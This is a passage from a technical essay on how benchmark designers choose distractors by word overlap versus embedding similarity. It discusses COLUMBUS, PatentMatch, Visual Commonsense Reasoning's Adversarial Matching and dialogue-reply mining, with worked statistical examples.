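But the embeddings contained more than shared words. For a question about how many judges sit on the Supreme Court, the top tokens included "justices" and "nine", the answer. The embeddings also lost some shared words. The encoder failed to find the passage for "Where was Michael Jack born?", and "michael" ranked low in that passage's embedding. It is hard to say how much the 63% proves, because a word shared by the question and the answer often names their topic, and an encoder that captured only the topic would also rank it highly. The encoder was also small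 by current standards, at 110 million parameters.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested current encoders more directly, including one with 8 billion parameters and one with 12 billion. Each item has a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a third sentence that shares most of the original's words but differs in meaning. An encoder passes if it places the sentence and its paraphrase closer to each other than either is to the third. The encoders were almost perfect when the third sentence named a different person or place. They did much worse when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom. A distractor that reverses the roles in the key may therefore be closer to the key in embedding space than a true paraphrase is.

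*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested encoders on a choice between a document with the answer and an artificial one without it. The artificial document was short and repeated the query's names and wording. Encoders chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. Several biases contribute to that figure, so it doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

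Embeddings can also be too coarse. *FORMBENCH* (Venugopal, Olivetti and Welch, 2026) tests whether systems can search about a million passages from chemical patents and find the one that answers a question. The other passages come from random patents in one version of the collection and from the same branch of chemistry in the second. A system scores 1 if it ranks the right passage first, less if it ranks it lower in the top ten, and 0 if the passage is not in the top ten.

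| System | Random passages | Same branch of chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.467 | 0.375 |
| OpenAI's large encoder | 0.213 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3 encoder, trained on these questions | 0.484 | 0.409 |

OpenAI's encoder could sometimes identify the right branch of chemistry, but it could hardly distinguish passages within a branch. The comparison favours BM25, because a language model wrote the questions from the passages and probably reused their words. The second collection also includes every other passage from the right passage's patent. Patents are repetitive, so some of these passages probably answer the question too, and a system loses points for ranking one of them first. Still, the trained encoder did better than BM25 on the same collection, so what embeddings can distinguish depends a good deal on their training.

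### Ten systems and a library of Arabic poems

In *What the Query Remembers*, Zouak, Mani and colleagues (2026) tested what predicts whether BM25 and nine encoders can find a classical Arabic poem from a description. In the 244 queries for the *Fann or Flop* collection, the searcher half-remembers the poem, and a third of the queries quote at least three of its words in a row. The 258 queries for the *Diwan* collection mostly just describe the poem's subject. On *Fann or Flop*, BM25 had the right poem in its top five for 74.6% of queries, about level with the best encoder, Qwen3-8B, at 71.7%. On *Diwan*, BM25 managed 39.2% and Qwen3-8B 74.8%.

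Zouak and colleagues then replaced the verses in the search index with short prose explanations written by a language model. An explanation may share more words with a query than the verses did, or fewer, and its embedding may be closer to the query's or further away. For each query they measured both changes and correlated each with the change in how well the system found the poem. These are the correlations for *Diwan*:

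| System | Change in word overlap | Change in embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| LaBSE | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| gte | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| silma-sts | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Muffakir-v2 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| jina-v3 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| mE5-large | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Word overlap was the better predictor for BM25, and embedding similarity was better for all nine encoders. On *Fann or Flop*, embedding similarity was better for eight of the nine.

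All the embedding similarities come from gte, which is itself one of the ten systems, so its 0.60 means little. The pattern holds when gte is excluded. Zouak and colleagues also wrote the queries themselves, so nobody knows how often real readers quote a poem rather than describe it. Most of the correlations are weak. For Qwen3-8B, a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation.

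The result also follows partly from how the rankers work. An encoder ranks poems by embedding similarity, and encoders resemble one another, so one encoder's similarities should predict another's successes, just as word overlap should predict BM25's. The table shows that the encoders do more than count shared words, but not that they measure meaning.

Better evidence for that comes from 20 queries that name only a theme, such as pride. Two of the researchers graded the poems that three systems had found, without knowing which system found which. They were instructed to give no credit for shared words. Both rated the poems found by the encoder jina-v3 above those found by BM25.

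The study also shows that encoders respond to wording. One researcher rewrote the quoted words in 79 queries but kept what each query asked for. BM25's success rate fell from 100% to 65%, Qwen3-8B's from 86% to 67%, and gte's from 78% to 41%, a slightly bigger drop than BM25's. Some of this sensitivity is appropriate, since a remembered line identifies a poem better than a paraphrase does, and any good system should use it. But if a designer wants one set of distractors that match in words and another that match in meaning, the second set will contain some of the first unless a filter on word overlap keeps them apart.

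### Two checks on a benchmark

The share of items on which BM25 ranks the right text first shows how much of a benchmark word matching alone can solve, and it takes little compute to measure. Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026) report this share for their two test sets in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, and the results above give it for several others.

| Queries | Texts to choose from | BM25 ranks a right text first |
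|---|---|---|
| LitQA2 | 145 paragraphs on average | 67% |
| DRUID | 2 to 5 passages | 66% |
| *Fann or Flop* | 4,687 poems | 65.6% |
| NQ | 16 paragraphs on average | 46% |
| Wikipedia questions | passages from 200 articles | 36.3% |
| *Diwan* | 3,500 poems | 24.8% |
| QASPER, questions about research papers | passages from about 1,500 papers | 22.7% |

The share is meaningful only relative to chance. On DRUID, blind guessing would be right about half the time, so 66% is a modest result, while 67% among 145 paragraphs is very strong. LitQA2 queries include the answer options, and therefore the words of the right answer, which helps BM25.

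Kuehlkamp and colleagues tried to remove shared wording from the Wikipedia questions. They rejected any question that shared four consecutive words with its passage, had a language model paraphrase the rest, and applied the filter again. BM25 still ranked the right passage first for more than a third of the resulting questions. Such a filter catches copied phrases, but BM25 can find the right passage from a single rare word it shares with the question.

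The check also tells us little if BM25 or TF-IDF chose the distractors, as in SCALR.

QuALITY, a set of 6,737 four-option questions about long articles and stories, avoids that problem because people wrote all the options. As a second check, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) picked the option with the highest fraction of words that occur anywhere in the article. This method was right on 26.6% of the questions, a score of 0.02 after correction for guessing.

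That is a good result for the benchmark, but the solver is weak. An article of about 5,000 tokens contains most common words, so the fraction of words found in the article is often similar for all four options. Comparing each option with the few sentences that best match the question would be a harder test.

Pang and colleagues had five annotators per question read the question and options, then gave them 40 seconds to skim the article or search it for keywords, and 5 more to answer. For about half of the questions, most of the five answered wrong, and these questions form the hard subset. With unlimited time, a majority vote of three other people was right on 93.5% of a sample, and on 89.1% of the hard questions in it.

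Models can sometimes answer questions that pass the word-overlap check without reading the article. Pang and colleagues trained models on only the questions and options, and the best scored 43.3%, or 38.2% on the hard subset. The same model scored 55.4% when given excerpts from the article. Corrected for guessing, these scores are 0.24 without the article and 0.41 with excerpts, so the best model of 2021 could achieve about 60% of its corrected score without the article. Some of this may come from common sense about how stories go, and some from cues in the options. Testing a model on the options alone would help to separate the two.

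In another run, Pang and colleagues used the correct answer as the query for choosing the excerpts, and accuracy on the development questions rose to as much as 78.3%. They conclude that even the right excerpts are not enough, since people still scored about 15 points higher. But excerpts chosen this way are likely to share more words with the correct option than with the other three. A model could therefore have gained many of the added points by matching words, even though matching words against the whole article hardly works on this benchmark.

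## COLUMBUS: combining word overlap with embedding similarity

*COLUMBUS* (Kraaijveld, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) finds distractors that resemble the right answer in both wording and meaning by adding the two similarities together. Its questions are rebus puzzles, which are pictures that stand for a word or phrase. In one, the digits 1111 appear inside the word MOON, in blue letters. The ones sound like "once", so the answer is "once in a blue moon".

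The benchmark has 1,005 puzzles with four options each. Of these, 634 use only text and 371 include at least one icon. A program generated the puzzles from a collection of almost 19,000 English phrases and compound words and took the distractors from the same collection.

### Two similarities in one score

The program compares the words visible in a puzzle with every other phrase in the collection:

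score = λ × Jaccard overlap + (1 − λ) × cosine similarity

The three phrases with the highest scores become the distractors. Kraaijveld and colleagues set λ to 0.8, so word overlap has four times the weight of embedding similarity. The embeddings come from a small Sentence-BERT encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

COLUMBUS expects word overlap to make the task harder because test-takers work from the visible words. If a puzzle shows DEAL in large letters (for "big deal") and only one option contains "deal", a test-taker can choose it without noticing the size of the letters. But word overlap can fail to find good distractors when a visible word occurs in no other phrase, or in too many to choose among by overlap alone. Embedding similarity helps in both cases, and it also finds phrases with synonyms of the visible words.

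With λ at 0.8, embedding similarity has little effect on the score. Suppose the visible words are "pull", "wool" and "eyes". Ignoring "the", the phrase "pull the plug" shares one of four distinct words with the puzzle, so its overlap is 0.25. If its cosine is 0.40, it scores 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.28. "Cotton on" shares no words, so it scores only 0.10 if its cosine is 0.50. Even a cosine of 1 would raise its score only to 0.20, which "pull the plug" gets from word overlap alone.

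Embedding similarity therefore mainly breaks ties, as in level 5 of ToolMATH, and fills places when few phrases share a word with the puzzle. This fits the published statistics, which show that the distractors include visible words from the picture in 92.3% of the puzzles, all but about 77.

The stated weights are also a poor guide to how much each part affects the ranking, because the two similarities vary by different amounts. Most phrases have an overlap of exactly zero, while cosines are spread over a wide range. *Learning What to Fail On* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) blends BM25 with cosine similarity to find examples for a prompt. It deals with this problem by subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation before applying the weights.

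### What the models found hard

The table gives accuracy on the puzzles, first with the picture alone and then with a written list of its elements, including details such as colour and size. Mistral 7B cannot process images, so it got only the list.

| Test-taker | Text puzzles | Icon puzzles | Text, with list | Icon, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (103 puzzles) | 98.0% | 93.2% | – | – |
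| GPT-4o | 80.9% | 83.3% | 90.6% | 93.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.6% | 77.5% | 87.5% | 90.6% |
| BLIP-2 Flan-T5 | 68.2% | 72.0% | 85.1% | 91.6% |
| CLIP | 56.2% | 52.6% | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | – | – | 70.6% | 73.7% |

These models are all old, and current ones would probably do much better. The human scores suggest that the items are sound, because people would not reach 98% if many distractors were also right. Distractors that resemble the answer are less likely to also be right in rebus puzzles than in questions about court holdings and legal arguments, because a similar phrase rarely fits the picture.

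Much of the difficulty seems to lie in reading the picture. GPT-4o gained about ten points when given the list of elements, and Mistral 7B answered more than 70% correctly without seeing a picture. Telling the models how the elements were arranged added only 1.5 points on average for text puzzles and 0.6 for icon puzzles. Kraaijveld and colleagues conclude that models rely mainly on the elements rather than the spatial relations between them.

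The options offer another explanation. In the wool puzzle, the key contains all three visible words, while a distractor such as "pull the plug" contains one. A solver that counts visible words would pick the key without using their arrangement. More than three quarters of the puzzles have two or three elements, and few distractors will match them all. Kraaijveld and colleagues say that future versions should include more puzzles that word matching cannot easily solve. They don't report how many of the current puzzles a solver that only counts words can solve.

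### Which resemblance misled the model?

COLUMBUS has no version with random distractors, so its results don't show how much the chosen ones lower the scores. Suppose GPT-4o scored 95% on the text puzzles with random distractors, instead of the 81% it scored with the chosen ones. The 14-point drop would be good evidence that similar phrases mislead the model. But, like the drop in *Mem2ActBench*, it would not show whether the model was matching words or confusing meanings, because a typical distractor shares a word with the puzzle and is also close in meaning compared with other phrases that share as many words.

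Checking whether models choose distractors with high overlap more often than those with high cosines would not cleanly separate the effects of word overlap and embedding similarity, because a phrase with little overlap gets onto the list only if its cosine is high. A puzzle with common visible words also has more overlapping phrases to choose from, and it may be easier for unrelated reasons. *CHARM* had the same problem when it compared different questions.

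A better approach is to swap only the distractors, choosing them by word overlap alone (λ = 1) or by embedding similarity alone (λ = 0).

### Two benchmarks that come close

No multiple-choice benchmark seems to have published separate scores for distractors found by word search and by embedding search on the same items. The closest experiment puts the distractors in the text a model reads. In *Haystack Engineering*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2025) give a model a question and the Wikipedia articles needed to answer it, then fill the remaining space with articles that BM25 word search, embedding search or a combination of the two ranks highly for that question. They tested 15 models and found that articles from embedding search were stronger distractors than those from BM25.

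False negatives are unlikely to explain that result. An added article that also contains the answer helps the model, whereas a multiple-choice option that is also right lowers the model's score. But the two kinds of search can return some of the same articles, and an article found by embedding search may also share many words with the question, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of wording from that of meaning.

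PatentMatch measures word overlap and embedding similarity separately but uses both in each question. It is part of *MoZIP* (Ni, Tan and colleagues, 2024), a multilingual benchmark on intellectual property. The test-taker reads a patent abstract and picks the most similar of four others. There are 500 questions in English and 500 in Chinese. The correct answer ranks low by BM25, which scores word overlap, and high by embedding similarity, and it shares the first patent's narrow class in the international patent classification. The distractors rank high by BM25 and low by embedding similarity, and they have a different classification code.

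In the printed example, the stem describes a foldable peanut planter with a "parallelogram-shaped hydraulic folding beam frame". One option is a foldable bed whose boards form a "parallelogram-shaped linked structure". This is a good lexical distractor because a reader who understands the words will reject it at once. The other options are less clear-cut, and two of them, a crop planter and a depth control for a seeder, also concern planting machines.

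A model that matches words should score below chance on PatentMatch. BELLE, a small model from 2023, got 14.2% on the English questions, where chance is 25%. With 500 questions, that is too low to be bad luck. BELLE may have chosen options because they shared words, but Ni and colleagues don't report which options it chose, and answers without a readable choice would also lower the score. They suspect that long inputs and unfamiliar text were the main difficulty for all the models. ChatGPT averaged 38.8% over the two languages. *PatentGPT* (2024) reports 66.3% for a version of GPT-4 from late 2023 and 69.1% for a model trained on patents.

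Because of how the items were built, a solver could get nearly all of them right by always picking the option that BM25 ranks lowest, or by always picking the option nearest to the stem according to OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the encoder Ni and colleagues used to build the items. Chikkamath, Andersson and Endres (2026), in *Evaluating Prior Art Search with Large Language Models*, call this a form of circularity, because search models and a classification scheme define the right answer, rather than independent experts. Scores for BM25 and embedding search would have exposed the problem, but, as they also point out, Ni and colleagues report neither.

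### Four sets of distractors for the same items

A cleaner test has to combine parts of published benchmarks. It keeps each item's stem and key fixed and changes only the distractors, using one set at a time. The Mill Street pool contains an example for each set.

| Set | Shared words | Closeness in meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | few | low | Salt lowers the freezing point of water. |
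| Lexical | many | low | A fallen branch closed the muddy path along the river bank. |
| Dense | few | high | The lender shortened its opening hours as visits by clients fell. |
| Both | many | high | The bank hired a manager from a rival bank to run the branch. |

The fourth set is optional. It is similar to the distractors that most searches return, and it would show whether the two kinds of resemblance do more harm together than separately.

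The lexical and dense searches overlap, so a designer needs to filter the top results of each. The sentence about the new bank manager, for example, comes second in both, so a model's failure on it would support both explanations. The lexical set is the 50 candidates with the highest BM25 scores, minus any that are among the nearest 10% of the pool by cosine. The dense set is the 50 candidates with the highest cosines, minus any that share more than one content word with the stem or the key, ignoring word endings.

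These limits are only starting points. The cosine limit is better stated as a share of the pool than as a fixed value because, as Tacheny found, a cosine of 0.8 means very different things with different encoders. Both searches should also use the same query text. If BM25 searched with the stem and the encoder with the key, a difference between the two sets could come from the query.

Filtering removes many of the most tempting distractors and may leave too few candidates when the pool is small. An alternative is to write the texts. For *IdioLink*, Golan Hashiloni, Fadlon and colleagues (2026) had a language model write some texts that use an idiom literally and others that express its figurative meaning in different words, which separates wording from meaning without any search. But distractors written by a model can carry traces of that model, as HellaSwag's apparently did.

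#### Why embedding search needs the whole pool

A common shortcut is to let BM25 fetch a few hundred candidates and have an encoder rank only those. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *BM25 Wins at Scale* to find "traps" for a benchmark of 500 questions about a fictional company's documents. A trap is a document on the same subject as the right one but with the wrong version, date or decision. For each question, they took BM25's top ten documents, then had an encoder rank BM25's top 200 (or top 1,000 for questions with no answer in the collection) and took ten more. A language model checked the candidates, and 326 traps remained.

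All of these distractors ranked fairly high in a word search, including those the encoder selected, so it would be a mistake to treat them as a mixture of lexical and dense distractors. A document that shares no words with the query, like the one about the lender's opening hours, could not have been included.

To check what they had missed, Wang and colleagues later ran the embedding search for 90 questions on all of the roughly 512,000 documents. On average, only 1.2 of the top ten documents were also among the candidates that the encoder had picked from BM25's results. If the encoder was the same, any top-ten document in BM25's pool would have been among those candidates too, so almost nine in ten of the nearest documents were outside the pool. The direct search also produced 115 traps, so a dense set can be found without BM25.

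Their filter is still worth copying. It keeps a document only if it is on the right subject and contains a specific factual error. This guards against false negatives better than a similarity limit does, because it requires identifying what is wrong with the distractor.

#### Random distractors from other items

Random options can differ from mined ones in ways unrelated to the stem. For example, mined sentences might be longer or more formal. *MUDDLE* avoids this by using the similar documents of one question as the random documents of another. Documents in both groups then come from the same sources and are 10 to 40 pages long, so they differ mainly in whether they are related to the question.

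GPT-5 mini answered 76.3% of the questions correctly with the source document alone. With two random documents added it scored 76.7%, and with two similar ones 73.7%. With four added, it scored 74.8% when they were random and 70.7% when they were similar. Combining both comparisons gives a p-value of 0.016, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 2% of the time. But that calculation counts each question twice, so the evidence may be weaker than it appears. The other two models showed no consistent gap.

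The method is easy to apply to multiple-choice items. Once every item has its lexical and dense distractors, a program can fill the random set with distractors from other items, half of them lexical and half dense. Some will be related to their new stem by chance, especially if the pool covers one narrow subject. This makes the random set a little too hard and the measured drops a little too small.

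### What each pattern of scores suggests

The drops in this table are relative to the same model's accuracy with random distractors.

| Lexical set | Dense set | Likely meaning | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| little or no drop | little or no drop | The model can reject both kinds of distractor. | It has memorised the items, a shortcut cue reveals the key, or the distractors are weak. |
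| large drop | little or no drop | The model relies on shared words. | The encoder found poor near misses, or more of the lexical distractors are in fact right. |
| little or no drop | large drop | The model relies on topic or general meaning. | Some dense distractors are paraphrases of the key. |
| large drop | large drop | Both kinds of resemblance mislead the model. | The sets overlap, or the model doesn't know the answers and guesses among plausible options. |
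| below chance | any result | The model prefers options that share words. | The answer sheet has errors, or unreadable answers count as wrong. |

A model with no information about the Mill Street office can still reject sentences about salt and violins. If the options are all about banks, it has to guess, and its score drops even though it didn't favor distractors for their wording or meaning. Recording which option a model picks and its confidence in that option would help identify such cases.

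One set may also be harder for everyone, because BM25 scores and cosine similarities have no common scale on which to match them. If a model loses 14 points on the lexical set and 6 on the dense set, the lexical distractors may just be better. Testing a second model helps, because a harder set should usually be harder for both models. If one model does worse on the lexical set and the other does worse on the dense set, a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the results. Human scores on both sets would be useful for the same reason.

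Two simple solvers can check whether the filters have separated wording from meaning. The first picks the option that BM25 ranks highest for the stem, extending the check that Kuehlkamp and colleagues use for whole collections. It should do badly on the lexical set and much better on the dense set. The second picks the option nearest to the stem by embedding and should show the reverse. If both solvers do equally badly on both sets, the filters have not worked as intended, and larger models' scores on these sets will be hard to interpret.

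### A worked example

Suppose two models answer 400 four-option items with each set of distractors. All the figures are invented. The last two columns count the items that a model got right with one hard set but not the other.

| Model | Random | Lexical | Dense | Right only with lexical distractors | Right only with dense distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 78% | 86% | 22 | 54 |
| B | 92% | 85% | 83% | 40 | 32 |

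Model A drops by 14 points with lexical distractors and by 6 with dense ones. To find out whether the difference could be luck, we can use McNemar's test, a standard test for two sets of yes-or-no results on the same items. It ignores the items that the model got right both times or wrong both times, because they don't favour either set. If the sets were equally hard for Model A, the other 76 items should split about evenly. They split 54 to 22:

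z = (54 − 22) / √(54 + 22) = 32 / 8.72 = 3.67

Chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in 1,000 tests. If we had treated the results as two unrelated samples of items, z would have been only 2.96. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because differences in difficulty between stems no longer add noise.

Model B's 72 items split 40 to 32, which gives a z of 0.94. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance more than a third of the time, so it is not good evidence that one set is harder for Model B. Both of its scores are well below its score with random distractors, though, so similar options of either kind seem to make the questions harder for it.

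Model A does 8 points better with dense distractors than with lexical ones, while Model B does 2 points worse. This 10-point difference has a standard error of about 3 points if we treat the models' results as independent. Stronger lexical distractors would not easily explain it, since both models were given the same options. Model A probably relies on shared words more than Model B does.

False negatives might still explain part of the result. Model A's 6-point drop with dense distractors amounts to 24 items. As with *Mem2ActBench*, explaining the whole drop would take twice as many items with a second good option, here 48 or 12% of the test, which is quite possible. Explaining the 14-point drop with lexical distractors would take 112 such items, or 28% of the test, which seems unlikely because those sentences were chosen to be far from the key in meaning.

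The number of items matters a good deal. The margin of error on the difference between two sets is roughly

1.96 × √(share of items that changed / number of items)

For Model A, 19% of the items changed, so the margin is 1.96 × √(0.19 / 400), or 4.3 points. With 100 items it would be 8.5 points, larger than the difference. Wang and colleagues also had a margin larger than the difference when they compared BM25 with an AI agent on 150 questions. BM25 scored 5.7 points lower, with a 95% interval from 11.6 points lower to 0.2 points higher.

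The experiment can be done in one run instead of three by putting one random, one lexical and one dense distractor in each item and counting which ones the model picks. Suppose a model makes 60 mistakes, of which 35 are lexical, 18 dense and 7 random. If lexical and dense distractors were equally tempting, their 53 picks would split at least this unevenly only about 3% of the time. But the options compete with one another, so a dense distractor that happens to be a correct answer can hide how tempting the lexical one was. The mixed version is good enough for a first look, but separate sets for each type are better for a benchmark that others will use.

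### Bias from a single encoder

The dense set depends on the encoder that finds it. An encoder may place two texts close together because of errors that no other system makes. Models related to it, by training data or by design, may do worse on those distractors than other models do. PatentMatch is an extreme case, since its encoder could answer nearly every question by reproducing its own ranking. Chikkamath and colleagues found the same dependence in a US patent office contest where the right answers for each patent were its 50 nearest neighbours according to one embedding model.

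Direct evidence comes from test sets built to defeat a particular model. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examined two ways of building such sets, one of them with 18 models. The sets were harder, but there were signs that they disadvantaged the model used to build them more than others. The paper recommends testing many models and not judging a set's difficulty by the model used to build it. An encoder that only retrieves texts has a milder influence, because nobody selects its results by whether a tested model fails. No one seems to have measured the size of the bias in that case.

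*QASC* took a step towards a remedy by using two models to select distractors. Each model scores the key and about 30 candidates. The candidates that fool the most models come first:

number of models fooled = count of models whose score for the candidate exceeds their score for the key

Ties go to the candidate with the larger total lead over the key. A candidate that narrowly beats the key in both models ranks above one that beats it by a wide margin in one model but loses in the other. This makes one model's unusual score less likely to decide the ranking.

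The selected distractors made the questions harder, at least for the same kind of model that selected them. A BERT reader with retrieved facts scored 86.4% on the original four-option questions, 83.3% with eight options that included random distractors, and 72.9% with eight options that included selected ones. After correction for guessing, these scores are 0.82, 0.81 and 0.69, so almost none of the drop came from adding more options. But the two selecting models, which were trained on different random options, were BERTs of the same design as the reader. Models this alike probably make most of the same mistakes, which may be why the reader's score didn't change when the designers tried using more of them to select options.

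Embedding search would be better with three encoders from different developers, accepting a candidate only if at least two of them rank it in their top 50. A candidate ranked 4th, 9th and 700th would pass, but one ranked 1st, 300th and 450th would not. A designer with more computing time could build a separate dense set with each encoder and test every model on all three. If a model did unusually badly on one encoder's set, the designer could report its average on the other two.

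Using several encoders makes false negatives more likely, because a sentence that several encoders place close to the key is less likely to be a quirk of one of them and more likely to mean the same thing. *QASC* gives an idea of how common right answers can be even in a pool chosen to avoid them. Three annotators reviewed the candidates for the development and test questions, and the designers removed every distractor that any of the three considered valid. The training questions, which skipped this check, had 30 options on average, while the development and test questions ended up with 26.9 and 26.1. The check therefore removed more than a tenth of the candidates, and the designers also dropped a fifth of the questions.

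If one distractor in ten is also a correct answer, an item with three distractors has a 27% chance of containing at least one. The rate could easily be higher for the dense set, because embedding search tends to rank paraphrases of the key near the top.

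## Visual Commonsense Reasoning and dialogue replies: retrieved wrong options that are right

A good distractor resembles the correct answer but is still wrong. These aims conflict because the texts most similar to the correct answer include paraphrases of it and other true answers.

*From Recognition to Cognition* (2018) handles the conflict between the aims with a formula that has one term for each. The paper introduced Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR), a benchmark of about 290,000 four-option questions on still images from films. The test-taker answers a question about the image, such as why one person is pointing at another, and then picks the best reason for that answer. Crowd workers wrote the questions, right answers and right reasons, but nobody wrote the wrong options.

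### Adversarial Matching

The method, called Adversarial Matching, takes every distractor from the right answers to other questions. A BERT model estimates P_rel, the probability that a candidate answers the question, and a second network estimates P_sim, the probability that it means the same as the correct answer. The second network checks whether either sentence follows from the other, because anything that follows from a true answer is also true. If the correct answer is "He is eating pancakes", then "He is eating" can't be a wrong option.

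The weight of answer j as a distractor for question i is

W(i, j) = log P_rel(question i, answer j) + λ × log(1 − P_sim(answer i, answer j))

The first term favours candidates that sound like an answer to the question. The second penalises candidates that mean the same as the key, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Maximum-weight matching then gives each question one answer from another question, using every answer exactly once, so that the total weight is as high as possible. Three rounds produce three distractors per question. In the second and third rounds, P_sim is the candidate's highest similarity to any option the question already has, which should keep the distractors different from one another.

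Here is an invented set of four questions, with made-up values of P_rel.

| Question | He does not want to get wet. | He is trying to stay dry. | He is changing a tyre. | He is looking for an oil leak. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why is the man holding an umbrella? | key | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Why is the boy running to the bus shelter? | 0.8 | key | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Why is the man kneeling beside the car? | 0.1 | 0.1 | key | 0.6 |
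| Why is the man lying under the car? | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | key |

Suppose P_sim is 0.99 for the two answers about rain and 0 for every other pair. With λ at 0.1, the value VCR uses for answers, "He is trying to stay dry" has a weight of ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.01 = −0.57 for the umbrella question, and "He is changing a tyre" has a weight of ln 0.2 = −1.61. The best matching swaps the two rain answers and the two car answers, for a total weight of −2.45. The car questions get good distractors, but the umbrella and bus shelter questions each get a second right answer.

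With λ at 1, the same swap totals −10.74. The best matching now totals −7.82 and gives the car answers to the rain questions and the rain answers to the car questions. None of these distractors is right, but a test-taker can immediately dismiss them all. The car questions have lost good distractors because each answer can be used only once per round. The real program matched answers in groups of 3,000, so it had many more alternatives.

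The example also shows that VCR's penalty is light. Multiplying P_rel by 0.01 to the power of 0.1 cuts it by 37%, so a near-certain paraphrase can still beat a somewhat less relevant candidate. For the reasons, λ was only 0.01, which makes the cut less than 5%. The designers chose these values by giving crowd workers 100 questions at each of several settings and keeping the settings at which the workers got about 90% right. This check guards against false negatives overall but doesn't rule them out in any particular item.

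### Why each answer is right once and wrong three times

An ordinary search can pick the same distractor for many items. A vague answer such as "He is upset" might be a distractor in thirty items and the key in one. A model trained on those items could learn that this answer is nearly always wrong and reject it without using the question. In VCR, every answer is the key of one item and a distractor in three others, so the text of an answer alone gives a 25% chance of being right, no better than guessing.

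Reuse also removes the differences in style that tend to separate right answers from wrong ones when people write the wrong ones. A BERT model trained on the options alone scored 27.6% on VCR, or 0.03 after correction for guessing. For TVQA, a five-option benchmark on television clips, people wrote the wrong answers, and the same kind of model scored 45.0%, or 0.31 after correction.

This protection applies only to each answer considered alone, so a model can still compare an answer with the question or with the other three options.

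### Cues that survived the matching

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Bias Mitigation in Multiple-Choice Visual Question Answering and Beyond*, tested a rule that picks the option sharing the most words and short phrases with the question. The rule needs no training and doesn't use the image. On VCR it was right 66.29% of the time, slightly more often than R2C (65.1%), the model VCR's designers built to reason about the images. Counting only shared mentions of people, mostly pronouns, gave 66.15%.

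The cue probably comes from moving answers between images. A worker who answers a question usually mentions the people in that question. An answer borrowed from another image mentions that image's people, so the program renumbers them to fit the new image, partly at random. The designers acknowledge that this can produce nonsense such as "person1 is kissing person1", which a crowd worker is unlikely to write as a right answer.

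Wang and colleagues also trained a model on the options alone and got 51.84%, far above the 27.6% in the original paper. They used RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, but the gap may owe more to how the models read the options. A model that scores each option separately gains little from the option alone. A model given all four can pick the one least like the others, which in VCR is often the key. The average cosine similarity was 0.31 between the key and its distractors and 0.36 among the distractors. The rule for the later rounds was supposed to keep distractors from resembling each other, but it has little effect at a λ of 0.1.

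Their main criticism is that Adversarial Matching discards good distractors to avoid false negatives. Their example describes an image in which a barber with glasses stands at his counter while another man waits in the chair. Changing "man" to "woman" makes the description wrong, yet its similarity to the original is 0.921. A true paraphrase about a male customer waiting for a stylist with glasses has a similarity of only 0.635. Any similarity limit low enough to remove the paraphrase would also remove the changed description, which is an excellent distractor.

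The example is a convincing argument against similarity limits. It is less clear that VCR weighted dissimilarity too heavily, since its penalty was so light. Wang and colleagues set λ to 1 in their own version of the formula. They point out that a typical key's 1,000th nearest answer in the data has a cosine of 0.34, so the average distractor, at 0.31, is less similar to the key than a thousand other candidates are. But most of those were probably in other groups, where the program could not use them. The program also chose distractors without using the image, which Wang and colleagues count as a separate fault.

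### How often a wrong option is right

Mining wrong replies for conversations is difficult because many different replies can follow the same line. *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation* (Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham, 2021) compares several sources of wrong replies for training models to choose the next line of a conversation. One source was a BM25 search that used the conversation as its query and excluded the known right replies. Other replies came from random conversations or from people who deliberately wrote wrong replies using words from the conversation. In one human-written example, Steven asks Julia to marry him and says he has already proposed five times, and the wrong reply offers five tips for a winning project proposal.

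Two further sources used language models. Mask-and-fill takes a fitting reply, blanks out parts of it, and fills the gaps as if the reply belonged to an unrelated conversation. Key-sem generates a new reply as if for an unrelated conversation, using keywords from the original conversation or related words.

Three annotators read five replies from each source for each of 100 conversations, marked those they found acceptable, and resolved disagreements by discussion. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *PNEG*, ran a similar check on the same collection of conversations with different annotators, and included replies by GPT-3. The table shows the share of supposedly wrong replies that the annotators accepted, out of 500 from each source.

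| Source of the replies | Gupta and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 2.0% | – |
| Random conversations | 1.0% | – |
| Key-sem | 0.8% | – |
| Mask-and-fill | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| People | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-3 | – | 4.2% |

BM25 returned ten acceptable replies and random choice returned five. If the two sources were equally likely to produce acceptable replies, a split at least that uneven would happen about 30% of the time. The difference between BM25's ten acceptable replies and the two by people is better evidence, since a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

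The annotators seem to affect the acceptance rate as much as the source of the replies does. Annotators in the later study accepted 3.5 times as many human-written replies as the earlier annotators did, and four times as many mask-and-fill replies. If they had been equally generous with the BM25 replies, the acceptance rate for those would have been 7% or 8% instead of 2%.

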